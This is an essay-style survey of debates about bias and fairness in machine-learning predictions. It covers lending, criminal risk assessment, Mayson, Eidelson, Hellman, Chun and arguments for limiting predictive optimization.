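| No | Yes | No | Defaulted |
| No | No | Yes | Defaulted |
| No | No | No | Defaulted |
| Yes | No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | None |

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that assign repayment or default to each of eight kinds of borrower, and four of them agree with all six records. For each of the two kinds without a record, two of the four rules predict repayment and two predict default. A program with no preference among these rules can't predict whether such a borrower will repay.

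Real learning methods do favour some rules over others. One might favour rules that use a single feature, and so predict repayment for anyone who pays their rent on time. Another might count favourable facts and predict repayment for anyone with at least two. Both rules fit the records perfectly, but only the first approves recent immigrants who pay their rent on time and have a new bank account and a new job.

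So the lender can't avoid inductive bias, but it can choose which one to accept. It can also lend to a few people of the kinds missing from its data and find out which rule works better. Mitchell's point therefore gives no reason to think that every learned model treats some group unjustly.

Johnson also uses "bias" neutrally in the claim that it exists wherever induction does. The nearest-neighbour method that reproduced a stereotype about older people and computers can also distinguish skis from snowboards by their length and width. Since the method is objectionable in the first task but harmless in the second, it can't alone explain what is wrong with the first.

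Johnson still expects harmful biases in practice. The assumption that light comes from above works because on Earth it usually does. By analogy, a program that must make accurate predictions in a society shaped by discrimination will adopt assumptions that fit that society, including stereotypes.

Better data collection would not always prevent this. Johnson describes three ways records could link old age with poor computer skills. A programmer might collect them at a library on a day when teenagers are teaching care-home residents to use social media. The person who labels the records might be prejudiced. Or the records might be accurate, because older people have had fewer chances to learn. A careful developer can correct a skewed sample or prejudiced labels, but accurate records would still contain the link.

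This argument is stronger than the one from induction alone, but it needs a premise about society, as another of Johnson's examples shows. A program sorts people into likely and unlikely presidents by their skin tone and how femininely they dress. Trained on past American candidates, it classifies anyone who dresses in a stereotypically feminine way as an unlikely president. If the records contained enough presidents who dressed that way, the feature would stop being useful and the same method would no longer produce the stereotype. Johnson admits that this remedy is slow, since prejudice is part of why voters have not elected such presidents.

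### Does every forecast repeat an unequal past?

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues directly from the state of society. The article concerns risk assessment in American criminal courts, and its main argument has three steps:

1. To predict is to find patterns in past events and assume that they will continue unless someone intervenes.
2. In a racially stratified society, many of the events that courts want to predict have happened more often to Black people than to white people.
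3. Any competent method will therefore predict those events more often for Black people.

The second step is well supported for arrests. In 2017 the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor offences and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high.

For calibrated scores, the conclusion follows by arithmetic, because each group's average score equals its base rate. In the loan example, any calibrated forecaster's average scores must therefore differ by 12 percentage points between the groups, whether the forecaster is a loan officer or a program. A forecaster could close the gap by giving everyone a score of 70%, but those scores would no longer distinguish good risks from bad ones.

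Mayson argues that this also applies to human judgement. Judges who estimate risk without an algorithm also look at past arrests and convictions, so they too project past inequality forward. Mayson compares an algorithm to a precise mirror of the past and a judge to a cloudy one. A court that stops using the algorithm still has the disparity but can no longer see it clearly.

However, the argument applies only to events that have occurred at different rates across the groups, and which group has the higher rate depends on the event. Mayson notes that white men have committed the vast majority of American mass shootings over three decades. People in senior financial jobs, who are disproportionately white men, commit a disproportionate share of major financial crime. A tool that predicted either crime would flag white men more often. The inequality that a forecast carries forward therefore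 depends heavily on what the developer chooses to predict, as Mayson stresses and the health-risk tool illustrates.

The records a model learns from may not reflect what happened. In 2017, American police made an arrest for 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences in national data. Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Mayson calls such a mismatch distortion and distinguishes it from a real difference in how often groups commit a crime. Distorted records can make a forecast more unequal than the past was. Rambachan and Roth proved that missing outcomes can also reverse the direction of a prejudice.

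Mayson worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests revealed little about a Black defendant. For a white man, three arrests were a serious warning sign. A model that ignored race would give both men the same score and overstate the Black man's risk. A forecast that took race into account would be more accurate and less unequal.

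Mayson argues that when the difference in behaviour is real, hiding it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In a study of juvenile offenders, the criminologist Richard Berk adjusted the data so that a model would predict rearrest for violence equally often for Black and white juveniles. The model then missed 92% of such rearrests among white juveniles and 98% among Black juveniles. Most violence occurs within racial groups, and the base rate was higher among Black juveniles, so the missed cases would probably have included more Black victims.

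This loss is real, but it comes from eliminating a gap in predictions of a rare event. Narrowing a gap can involve a much smaller loss, as it did when Höltgen and Oliver dropped protected attributes. Mayson shows that some inequality in accurate predictions is unavoidable while base rates differ, but the gaps in existing systems may still be larger than they have to be.

### From unequal predictions to wrongful decisions

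Even when a gap in predictions is unavoidable, the gap in decisions also depends on how the predictions are used. Mayson makes the same distinction, writing that risk assessment "must reflect the past; it need not dictate the future." The lender's threshold turned a small difference in average scores into a large one in approvals, and a public guarantee could remove the difference in approvals without changing any score. In the health-risk case, a high score brought extra care, so an accurate prediction that more Black patients were seriously ill would have helped them.

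People can also add inequality after the prediction. Mayson reports Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, which introduced risk scores for pretrial release decisions. Judges in rural, mostly white counties responded to the scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents, and white defendants benefited disproportionately.

To conclude that a decision is wrong, a critic therefore needs a further premise about the decision itself. Eidelson (2021) offers one in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, arguing that inequality does special damage when it follows race or gender. If members of a visible group have had fewer opportunities, employers can gain by treating membership as a sign of lower skill. People who expect that treatment have less reason to invest in their skills, which makes the sign more reliable. Segregated neighbourhoods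 concentrate the losses, and stigma weakens public sympathy. Eidelson contrasts the harsh response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the milder response to opioids in white communities.

Choosing the best-qualified people keeps this pattern going, because past disadvantage lowers people's qualifications. The objection would apply even to an employer who knew exactly how well every applicant would perform.

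Imperfect predictions usually make bias worse. Strong candidates from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other strong candidates, so their success is harder to predict. In the loan example, members of group B make up 46% of the applicants who would repay (320 of 700), but only 20% of those the lender approves.

Eidelson's premise makes the moral question depend on consequences. Suppose a bank relaxes its criteria to give more mortgages to Black applicants, and many of the new borrowers lose their homes. Eidelson accepts that the stricter criteria might then do more to reduce racial inequality, even though they approve fewer Black applicants. On this view, whether it is right to use an accurate prediction can depend on the setting, and judging a rule requires finding out how it affects people's lives.

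### Does recognising a pattern impose a category?

*Pattern Discrimination* (Apprich, Chun and colleagues, 2018) criticises an earlier stage, when people or programs decide what counts as a pattern. The media theorist Clemens Apprich points out that "discriminate" originally meant to distinguish. Computer scientists still use "pattern discrimination" for imposing an identity on data to extract information from it. Apprich thinks this step is political because somebody decides which differences matter and which are noise.

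The artist Hito Steyerl gives an example in the same book. Analysts studying the customers of a luxury hotel chain found that teenagers from a wealthy Middle Eastern country were frequent guests. They dismissed the records as errors until someone discovered that the teenagers were real. If nobody had checked, the analysis would have confirmed the analysts' own idea of a rich hotel guest.

The example is convincing about the danger, but it also shows that people can correct a bad category with facts. Apprich does not think anyone can stop filtering, which the book's final chapter calls an essential part of human and nonhuman cognition. How far particular patterns rest on racist, sexist or classist beliefs remains an open question, and the answer can differ from one system to another.

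Wendy Hui Kyong Chun makes a more specific criticism of social network analysis, which relies on homophily, the principle that similar people tend to form connections. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word in a 1954 study of friendships in two housing projects, one of which had both Black and white residents. They also found friendships between dissimilar people, and asked what produced each kind. When they studied how shared values affected friendship, they compared "liberal" and "illiberal" white residents. They had classified all the Black residents as liberal, so they left out their answers. Chun argues that homophily was a finding that needed explaining, and that later researchers turned it into an assumption they use to explain other things.

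In a town with equal numbers from groups A and B, segregation might make every neighbourhood 90% one group. If residents befriend their neighbours without regard to group, 90% of their friends will be from their own group. A social network that treats this pattern as a preference will recommend mostly people from the same group, even after someone moves to a mixed neighbourhood. In an integrated town, residents who chose friends the same way would have equal numbers from both groups.

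Network researchers partly answer this by distinguishing baseline homophily, which results from who is available to meet, from inbreeding homophily, which is any similarity beyond that. But someone has to define who is available. If it means people in the neighbourhood, availability explains all of the 90%. If it means everyone in the town, availability explains 50%, and the other 40 points look like a preference for one's own group. Chun complains that a standard review of the causes of homophily lists geography, family ties and workplaces but omits racism.

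This is a good criticism of one modelling assumption, but it does not show that segregation is inherent in network analysis. A developer can measure where people live or recommend contacts in another way. Chun calls for collaboration with network scientists on new algorithms and starting assumptions, rather than rejecting the field.

Chun also argues that predictions can cause the outcomes they predict. Chicago police used personal histories and social ties, but not explicit racial categories, to list people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Researchers found no reduction in homicides, but people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as similar people to be arrested for a shooting. Part of that difference may reflect real risk that the comparison missed. Police may also have harmed people by using the list to watch them more closely, and any extra arrests that resulted would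 make the list seem more accurate than it was.

### What the history of correlation proves

Chun's 2021 book *Discriminating Data* traces these problems further back, connecting the history of correlation to that of eugenics. Francis Galton, who introduced correlation as a statistical measure in the 1880s, also coined the word "eugenics" for the project of improving the human population through selective breeding. Beer (2021), in *Book Review*, quotes Chun's claim that "correlation contains within it the seeds of manipulation, segregation and misrepresentation".

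Correlation doesn't always serve segregation, whatever its origins. ProPublica and the researchers who examined the health-risk tool also looked for statistical associations with race, and they used them to expose discrimination.

The history is better evidence of a habit of treating differences between groups as natural and permanent, as eugenicists did. A lender would make a similar mistake if it attributed South's 60% repayment rate to the character of the people there, when the cause might be low wages or strict record-keeping. Chun's other claim, that grouping similar people amplifies past inequality, doesn't depend on history. Anyone can test it by comparing gaps between groups before and after a decision.

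Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book. Beer praises its historical detail and calls it perhaps the most telling book yet on the topic, although the idea that data helps produce the outcomes it predicts was already established among critics of data. Beer's main reservation is about Chun's account of political power, which seems to fit poorly with the rest of the argument. *The Banality of Big Data*, a review from the digital medical humanities, calls the work on eugenics an important contribution to medical ethics. This praise supports the value of the history, but it is not evidence that current methods discriminate because of their origins.

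### Is it wrong to judge one person by many?

Chun also objects that networks interpret each person's actions through the behaviour of people "like" them. Many people share this discomfort. Of the 500 applicants the lender refuses in South, 300 would have repaid, and they are denied loans because of what their neighbours did.

But evidence about a person's own conduct also depends on comparisons with other people. A missed rent payment counts against an applicant only because other people who missed payments have defaulted more often. Without such comparisons, neither a lender's model nor a human loan officer could learn anything from an applicant's record.

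A narrower complaint still holds despite this reply, which is that the lender is ignoring better evidence, particularly evidence of people's own choices. If the lender could easily obtain the rent records that separate South's good risks from its bad ones, it has little excuse for relying on applicants' addresses, and it can fix the problem by using those records. Eidelson accepts that some common forms of discrimination wrong people by failing to respect their equality or autonomy, but does not base the case against accurate predictions on that failure.

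Hellman makes a different argument about how a person came to have a feature that predicts a bad outcome. As Eidelson explains it, a decision-maker compounds an injustice if the decision adds to the harm the injustice caused and the decision-maker takes the injustice or its effects as a reason for the decision.

Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A state that denies them early release for that reason makes them suffer again because of the abuse. Hellman says the same of a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner beat her. By contrast, someone who opens a shop near a rival weakened by a robbery adds to the rival's harm, but does not compound the injustice unless the robbery or its effects are part of the reason for opening. Hellman extends the argument to machine learning, where decisions based on a model may disadvantage people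 for many such features without anyone knowing how they acquired them.

Eidelson doubts that compounding an earlier injustice is a separate wrong. These examples trouble people partly because the decision burdens someone who is already badly off, which would matter just as much if bad luck had caused their situation. They also trouble people because an insurer who profits from knowing about abuse seems to treat the abuse as acceptable. Eidelson tests this with the case of a wealthy, recent African immigrant whom an employer rejects because of a generalisation about Black applicants. The rejection may not add to any injustice she suffered earlier, but it seems wrong for much the same reason.

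Eidelson then changes the prison example so that the state uses a personality test that measures a tendency to violence, and a prisoner fails it because childhood abuse affected his personality. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for their situation.

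Many predictors resemble the personality test. Criminal records would probably help predict reoffending, and job histories would probably help predict performance, even in a just society. Hellman's account also does not cover some familiar cases of indirect discrimination. A minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men, but injustice is not the reason women are shorter. Eidelson's argument about group inequality covers both kinds of case.

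In a published reply, Hellman maintains that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself, and suggests that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions. The personality test is a strong example against Hellman, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the state owes special consideration to people whom earlier wrongs made dangerous. The dispute is also hard to settle in practice, because a developer would need to know why each person has each feature to apply Hellman's test, and to forecast effects on a whole society to apply Eidelson's.

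### Learning, society or use?

Asking when the problem would go away can help show what each claim is about. The table covers two hypothetical cases, first a society without inequality between groups, and then today's society if institutions used predictions only to offer people help.

| Claim | Society without inequality between groups | Predictions used only to offer help |
|---|---|---|
| Learning requires assumptions | Still true | Still true |
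| Predictions judge one person by data about others | Still true | Still true, but easier to accept |
| Accurate predictions differ between groups | No longer true of outcomes that inequality causes | Still true, and may favour the worse-off group |
| Assuming that similar people cluster preserves segregation | No segregation to preserve | Possible, if help spreads through existing networks |
| Decisions compound earlier injustice | Only individual injustices remain | Mostly avoided |
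| Selection keeps group inequality going | Nothing to keep going | Help could reduce it |

The first two claims concern learning itself, and neither implies that a group suffers injustice. Mayson's claim about predictions and Chun's about clustering depend on society being unequal. Hellman's and Eidelson's objections also start from injustice or inequality, but they concern using predictions to deny people things. A critic who says that bias is inherent in machine learning may be using a true claim from the top of the table to support a conclusion that requires one from the bottom.

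### Is a person easier to correct than a model?

Some researchers think models offer a better chance of reducing discrimination than people do. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that investigators can potentially examine an algorithm's decisions in ways they can't examine a person's. They also think algorithms can protect people from the explicit and implicit prejudices of human decision-makers.

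Mayson similarly argues that a judge may not know why a defendant seemed dangerous, but an auditor can measure how a tool's scores differ by race and demand a change. Mayson also cites a 2016 review of tools used in American parole and probation, which found overwhelming evidence that structured assessments were more reliable and accurate than unstructured ones.

Two cases support this view. Researchers could test a language model on thousands of pairs of applications that differed only in the name, but a recruiter who saw the same CV twice would soon notice. Researchers also traced the health-risk tool's disparity to its label, which the manufacturer could change. The hospital's doctors, by contrast, had corrected little of the disparity.

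However, the advantage depends on being able to see how a system makes its decisions. Barcelona's employment agency could not inspect its vendor's matching method, and a language model's explanations can leave out what changed its decision. Eidelson cites work by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas on the difficulty of observing, auditing and understanding algorithms. Being able to change a model doesn't guarantee a good result either, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model.

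Mayson adds other warnings. The evidence that tools predict better than people is not conclusive, and in one study untrained volunteers predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS. Officials may trust a score too much because it looks scientific. A faulty tool can harm far more people than one bad judge, and its owners may lack the skill or money to fix it. If judges make their own predictions on top of a tool's, the defendant may suffer from the biases of both.

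The comparison with people is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace a model's predictions with a judge's or caseworker's, but it doesn't address the view that certain decisions should be made without predicting anybody's behaviour. For example, a place that stops seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours no longer has to choose between a judge's estimate of risk and a program's in those cases.

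## What do interpretive and limit-aware approaches propose?

Some critics of prediction would keep it but want people to question what data mean before acting on them, as a historian questions a document. Others would limit the decisions that a prediction may support. Under either proposal, a model can be objectionable even if it passes every statistical test of fairness, because neither proposal begins by comparing rates between groups.

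### Asking what the data mean

Hermeneutics, the discipline of interpreting texts, began with oracles and scripture and later became part of literary criticism. The media theorist Florian Cramer applies it to data in "Crapularity Hermeneutics", an essay in the book by Apprich and colleagues. The title plays on the "singularity", the moment when machines supposedly overtake people. Cramer instead expects badly maintained systems to pile up.

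Cramer borrows a distinction from linguistics between syntax (the form of symbols), semantics (their meaning) and pragmatics (what people do with them). A program can count and correlate symbols, and an organisation can act on the result. According to Cramer, analytics goes from form to action without the step of interpreting meaning.

One of the essay's examples comes from a 1982 book by the computer scientist Jacques Vallee. In November 1979 a petrol station operator near Paris reported three young men in a suspicious-looking car. The police checked the number plate against a central file, which listed the car as stolen, and armed officers stopped it. A bullet hit one of the men in the face. The car had been stolen in 1976, but the insurer had recovered and resold it, and the driver had bought it legally ten days before. Nobody had updated the file, so the police treated an entry that had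 once been true as current.

Cramer also argues that analysts interpret data all the time without admitting it. Someone decides which answers a gender field allows, how a camera renders skin, and which statistical method suits the problem. Cramer therefore scorns a proposal to remove sexism from word embeddings with another algorithm, because it would leave those earlier choices unchanged. If Cramer means that technical corrections are useless, that goes too far, since the health-risk tool's new label was a useful technical correction. But somebody first had to notice that "cost" did not mean "need", so the case supports Cramer's main point.

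The essay offers no method for choosing between interpretations. Coston and Kawakami (2022) come closer in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They draw on validity theory, which social scientists use to judge whether a measure captures what they intend it to. They turn its concepts into questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it, for an organisation to discuss and answer in writing before it builds a model.

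### One field of the loan data

The model uses the "default" field in the lender's records as a fact about the borrower. Someone taking an interpretive approach would ask who filled it in, under what rule, and what else the entry could mean.

In the example, branch staff filled it in, and one branch was stricter than the other. The rule for what counts as a default matters as much as the staff who apply it. Banks commonly count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, but a lender could choose 30 days, or count anyone who ever missed a due date. Under the 90-day rule, someone who paid on day 95 after a stay in hospital gets the same entry as someone who never paid.

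| What may lie behind a "default" | What the lender could do about it |
|---|---|
| The borrower never repaid | Count the loss |
| The borrower repaid in full, but late | Change the label |
| A high interest rate made the instalments unaffordable | Try a lower rate |
| The main local employer closed that year | Check whether the old figures still apply |
| Staff credited a payment to the wrong account | Correct the record and tell the borrower |

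The interest rate matters particularly because the lender sets it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that charging more for a loan can make repayment less likely, and different repayment options can change the default rate. A model that scores someone as risky may therefore lead to terms that make the person default.

Reading the files can settle some of these questions with little work. Suppose the South branch has records of 500 past borrowers and marked 200 of them as defaulters, which gives the recorded repayment rate of 60%. An employee picks 50 of the 200 files at random and finds that 25 of those borrowers repaid in full. If half of all 200 did the same, the real repayment rate is 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%. Allowing for chance in the sample, it probably lies between 74% and 86%, which is above the lender's threshold of 70%. Reading 50 files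 would then be enough to reverse 500 refusals. If only five of the 50 borrowers had repaid, the estimate would be 64%, and the lender would have better evidence for keeping the refusals.

This exercise tells the lender what its label means. It does not tell the lender whether it may judge applicants by their neighbours.

### Using a biased model as a diagnosis

Chun proposes that when models trained on discriminatory data predict continued inequality, people treat those predictions like climate models' forecasts of a hotter world, as outcomes to prevent. On this view, Amazon's recruitment program was a bad way to choose staff but possibly useful evidence of how the company had chosen them before.

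Mayson sets out how such a diagnosis could work in criminal justice. Researchers first check whether a tool predicts equally well for each group and, if it does not, look for the reason. Where past arrests are less predictive for Black defendants, as in New Orleans, Mayson takes this as a sign that police and prosecutors have pursued Black people too readily, which is a reason to change policing as well as the tool.

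A tool may instead predict equally well for both groups but give one group higher scores because that group's base rate is higher. Officials then need to know what causes the difference. If the records are less complete for one group, officials should improve those records. If police make arrests for trivial offences mainly in Black neighbourhoods, officials should change that practice and reconsider whether to predict such arrests at all.

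The interpretive approach is weakest when it infers a cause from a pattern. The penalty that Amazon's program gave women could reflect prejudiced hiring, the mix of applicants, or both. Investigators can use a model to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to find out what happened.

### What comparisons between groups leave out

Some critics think the idea of discrimination is too narrow for the harms in question. In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) identifies three weaknesses that work on fair algorithms has inherited from American anti-discrimination law. The first is a search for culprits. Courts came to look for a blameworthy person whose conduct caused a specific harm, so they could not address wider social conditions. Hoffmann thinks engineers repeat this mistake when they look for "bad data" or "bad algorithms".

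Another weakness is examining one attribute at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when they alleged racism and with white women when they alleged sexism. A bias audit that checks race and sex separately can miss discrimination in the same way. If four groups are the same size and an employer hires 30% of Black men and white women but only 10% of Black women and white men, the hiring rates are equal by race and by sex.

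Hoffmann also objects to focusing too heavily on a short list of goods, chiefly rights, opportunities and resources. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives an example of what this can miss. Some employers make applicants play computer games or answer recorded questions for a program to assess. When journalists tested one such product, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A product could be this arbitrary with every group and still pass a bias audit. Narayanan considers it demeaning to make someone's livelihood depend on performing for such a program. Employers mostly use these tools to fill jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them, so comparing applicants for any single job would not reveal who bears the harm.

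Andrew Selbst and colleagues explained in 2019 why computer scientists tend to overlook such things. Their training teaches abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper describes five "traps" that result:

- **Framing:** checking whether scores are fair without checking what officials do with them.
- **Portability:** moving a tool to a place or purpose it does not suit.
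- **Formalism:** treating fairness as a formula, when people also care about procedure and about being able to object.
- **Ripple effects:** forgetting that people change their behaviour once a tool arrives.
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the best answer must be a piece of technology.

Kentucky's risk scores are a good example of the framing trap. The racial difference came from how judges in different counties responded to the scores, so no test of the scores alone could have found it.

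Birhane and Cummins (2019), in *Algorithmic Injustices*, propose a "relational ethics" to address such problems. They argue that developers should begin with the people a system harms most and try to understand why a pattern exists before using it to predict. Developers should also accept that sorting people helps to create a social order, and keep their definitions of fairness open to revision. For the lender, this would mean talking to refused applicants in South before training a model. The paper is a brief statement of principles and gives no guidance for cases where two badly affected groups want different things.

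### Letting affected people write the criteria

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers let the people affected by a model define fairness. They showed 18 people with no AI training a credit model trained on 1,000 German loan records. In sessions of about 95 minutes, each participant described fairness in their own words and then turned the description into a measurable test, with help from software and a researcher. The participants wrote 47 criteria in all.

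| Type of criterion | Number | People who wrote one |
|---|---|---|
| One existing fairness measure | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing measures combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model may use features | 18 | 12 |

The participants' concerns went well beyond the usual protected attributes. Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure applied it to age or gender. One person wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of approval as creditworthy people in other jobs. Another wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use these records usually protect only the young.

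Nine people gave ten criteria that required the developer to exclude certain features. Gender was a common choice, and some people also objected to a feature about applicants' telephones. This most popular kind of rule is a version of fairness through unawareness, which can widen a gap between groups as well as narrow it. One participant wanted a model whose prediction would stay the same if the applicant's gender alone changed, and which also approved men and women at equal rates. A model that doesn't use gender automatically meets the first condition but can easily fail the second.

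The participants were not necessarily wrong, since someone may object to a lender using gender regardless of the effect on approvals. But people who want to exclude a feature to help a group need to see approval rates with and without it before they decide. Luo and colleagues took a first step by showing participants, at the end of the session, how the model did on their criteria.

The study was small, covered only credit, and recruited participants through a university. The researchers explained eight standard measures before anyone wrote a criterion. They also presented the "good credit" and "bad credit" labels in the old records as the truth. Participants could question every feature but had no tool for questioning what the model predicted.

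### When risk should not justify force

Mayson separates judgements of risk from judgements of blame. Blame concerns what someone has freely done and can justify punishment. Risk is an estimate of what may happen, and a person can be risky through no fault of their own. A high score is therefore at most a reason for a court to do whatever prevents the most harm with the least burden, including the burden on the defendant, and not a reason to condemn anyone.

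Mayson thinks that if the risk that matters is serious violence, and the available records do not fairly represent who commits it, the state has no basis for using force based on a prediction. It may not predict "any arrest" instead because arrests are easier to count. The same rule applies to a judge's intuition, so courts could not satisfy it by removing the software.

A survey that Mayson later ran with Megan Stevenson suggests that the limit should be strict even where measurement is good. According to Narayanan, they asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people risky enough to detain. For example, if a month in jail is half as bad as suffering a serious assault, detaining someone for a month prevents more harm than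 it causes only if the person would otherwise have more than a 50% chance of committing such an assault that month, and very few defendants pose a risk that high.

Mayson, like Green, proposes support for most people with high scores, such as help with housing, work, treatment or a suspended driving licence. She would reserve detention for acute threats. A higher false positive rate for Black defendants would then matter much less, because defendants wrongly given high scores would get help.

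Some evidence suggests that this can work. A federal court programme in eastern Pennsylvania admits only people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Judges ask them what they need, and volunteers and officials help to provide it. Over 11 years, 15% of participants had a new arrest or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. Participants were not randomly assigned, so those who joined may already have been more likely to succeed. Mayson, who once volunteered there, concedes that support often disappears in practice. Under a policing strategy called focused deterrence, officers are supposed to threaten likely offenders with punishment and also offer them help, but early evidence from Chicago suggested that the help never came.

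### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues extend the argument for limits to many other fields. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome and then use the prediction to make decisions about individuals. COMPAS fits this definition. A program that copies human graders' marks does not, because it does not predict the future. A program that sends police to certain areas is also excluded, because it does not make decisions about individuals.

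The paper makes seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The label seldom matches what people care about.
- The training data seldom match the setting where people use the system.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- Changing the algorithm cannot remove the causes of differences between groups.
- A proper right of appeal costs so much that it cancels the savings from automation.
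- People learn to game the system.

Predicting which students will drop out illustrates the first objection. A model may give the same high risk to a student who is failing courses and one who plans to move to a different city, but tutoring would help only the first. To find out whom tutoring helps, a college has to study its effects as well as the risk of dropping out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for doing this.

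Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences, including tools for lending, hiring, child protection and life insurance. They found some evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. But in 34 of these 56 combinations, including all seven for the life insurance tool, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often because the company disclosed so little. The results are stronger evidence that these problems are common than that each tool has all seven.

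They conclude from this that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer shows otherwise, and they offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. They do not propose a ban. A travel company that predicts who might like a holiday needs little justification. They ask for more justification when the consequences are severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the system hands out burdens instead of opportunities.

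They also suggest replacements. A college could admit students by lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, acknowledging that it cannot tell which of them will do best. Governments can use simple categories, as the United States did when it gave COVID-19 vaccines first to groups such as the elderly. Narayanan mentions a study arguing that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives. But that policy would have rewarded risk-taking and left the frail waiting, and using categories allowed officials to weigh such considerations openly.

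### When help does not require individual predictions

In 2024 Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt used a mathematical model to study when an agency needs to predict individual outcomes, rather than use averages to direct help to whole schools, neighbourhoods or hospitals. In their model, individual prediction does better only when inequality between these units is low and the budget is high.

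Suppose a city can afford tutoring for 200 of the 1,000 pupils in two schools, and 350 pupils are at risk of failing. Building a prediction model would cost as much as 60 tutoring places, and three-quarters of the pupils it picked would really be at risk.

| | Very unequal schools | Equal schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils at risk in the first school | 300 of 500 | 175 of 500 |
| Pupils at risk in the second school | 50 of 500 | 175 of 500 |
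| At-risk pupils reached by 200 random places in the first school | 120 | 70 |
| At-risk pupils reached by 140 places with the model | 105 | 105 |

The model is a waste of money if the schools are very unequal, because the city already knows where to send the tutors, but it is worth buying if they are equal, because school averages then don't help the city decide. A larger budget also makes the model more worthwhile, because the model's cost takes up a smaller share of the money and because the needier school eventually runs out of pupils to tutor.

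An agency that already has a model faces a similar choice between improving it and helping more people. Narayanan cites Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) among work showing that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than improving the model. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) argues that an agency that waits for more data may make better predictions but help people too late.

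These results are better suited to allocating tutoring than to deciding whom to detain, because giving a tutoring place to a pupil who did not need it wastes some money, while detaining everyone in a dangerous neighbourhood would be a gross injustice.

### Abstention and statements of scope

A less drastic limit is to let a model decide only the cases it can judge well. In the loan example, the lender could approve applicants from North automatically and send those from South to a loan officer who checks their rent records. Using those records would add $60,000 to the lender's profit, so the checks would be worthwhile if they cost less than $120 for each of the 500 applicants from South. However, more people in group B would have to wait for an officer, 400 compared with 100 in group A.

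Abstention can also make a model less fair. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that letting a classifier skip the cases it is least confident about usually raised its average accuracy but could widen the difference in accuracy between groups. A model that is confidently wrong about a minority group will not abstain when it should.

Developers can also state in advance what a model is for. "Model cards", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, list a model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its results for different groups. Two examples from Wang and colleagues show why this could help. Courts across the United States use a risk tool that its developers tested on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. The Public Safety Assessment, another risk tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 places, but some places that use it have less than a tenth of the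 rate of violent reoffending found in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

A statement of scope helps only if developers write it honestly and users obey it. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2024 that, across 32,111 model cards on the website Hugging Face, the limitations section was among those that developers most often left empty. Vendors also have an incentive to use such statements to avoid blame. Narayanan describes companies that sell a tool as fully automatic and, when it makes mistakes, point to small print requiring that a human always decide.

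### What happens if nobody uses the model?

A common complaint about all these approaches is that they seldom specify which decision to make, and this is true of Cramer's approach and relational ethics. A loan officer who has carefully interpreted the word "default" still has to decide whether to approve the loan. Narayanan, who is sympathetic, says that structural critics have mostly asked "somewhat blunt" questions, such as which systems anyone should build, because they have engaged less with technical detail. The complaint does not apply to a lottery, a rule against detaining people on the basis of arrest records, or Shirali and colleagues' test. The lender could also learn more about whom to approve by reading 50 files than from any of the statistical fairness measures.

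The lack of measured effects is a more serious problem. Nobody knows how often interpretation changes a decision, or whether the 27 questions have stopped a harmful system. Technical repairs have a similar gap, as defenders of interpretation can point out, because researchers usually test them on old data sets and seldom find out whether they improved anyone's life. This is a good reason to ask for better evidence about both approaches, but it doesn't show that interpretation works.

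Perhaps the most important objection is Mayson's, that rejecting a model leaves people to make the prediction. This could mean giving up large benefits. Narayanan describes a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others in which using predictions to decide whom to jail before trial could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

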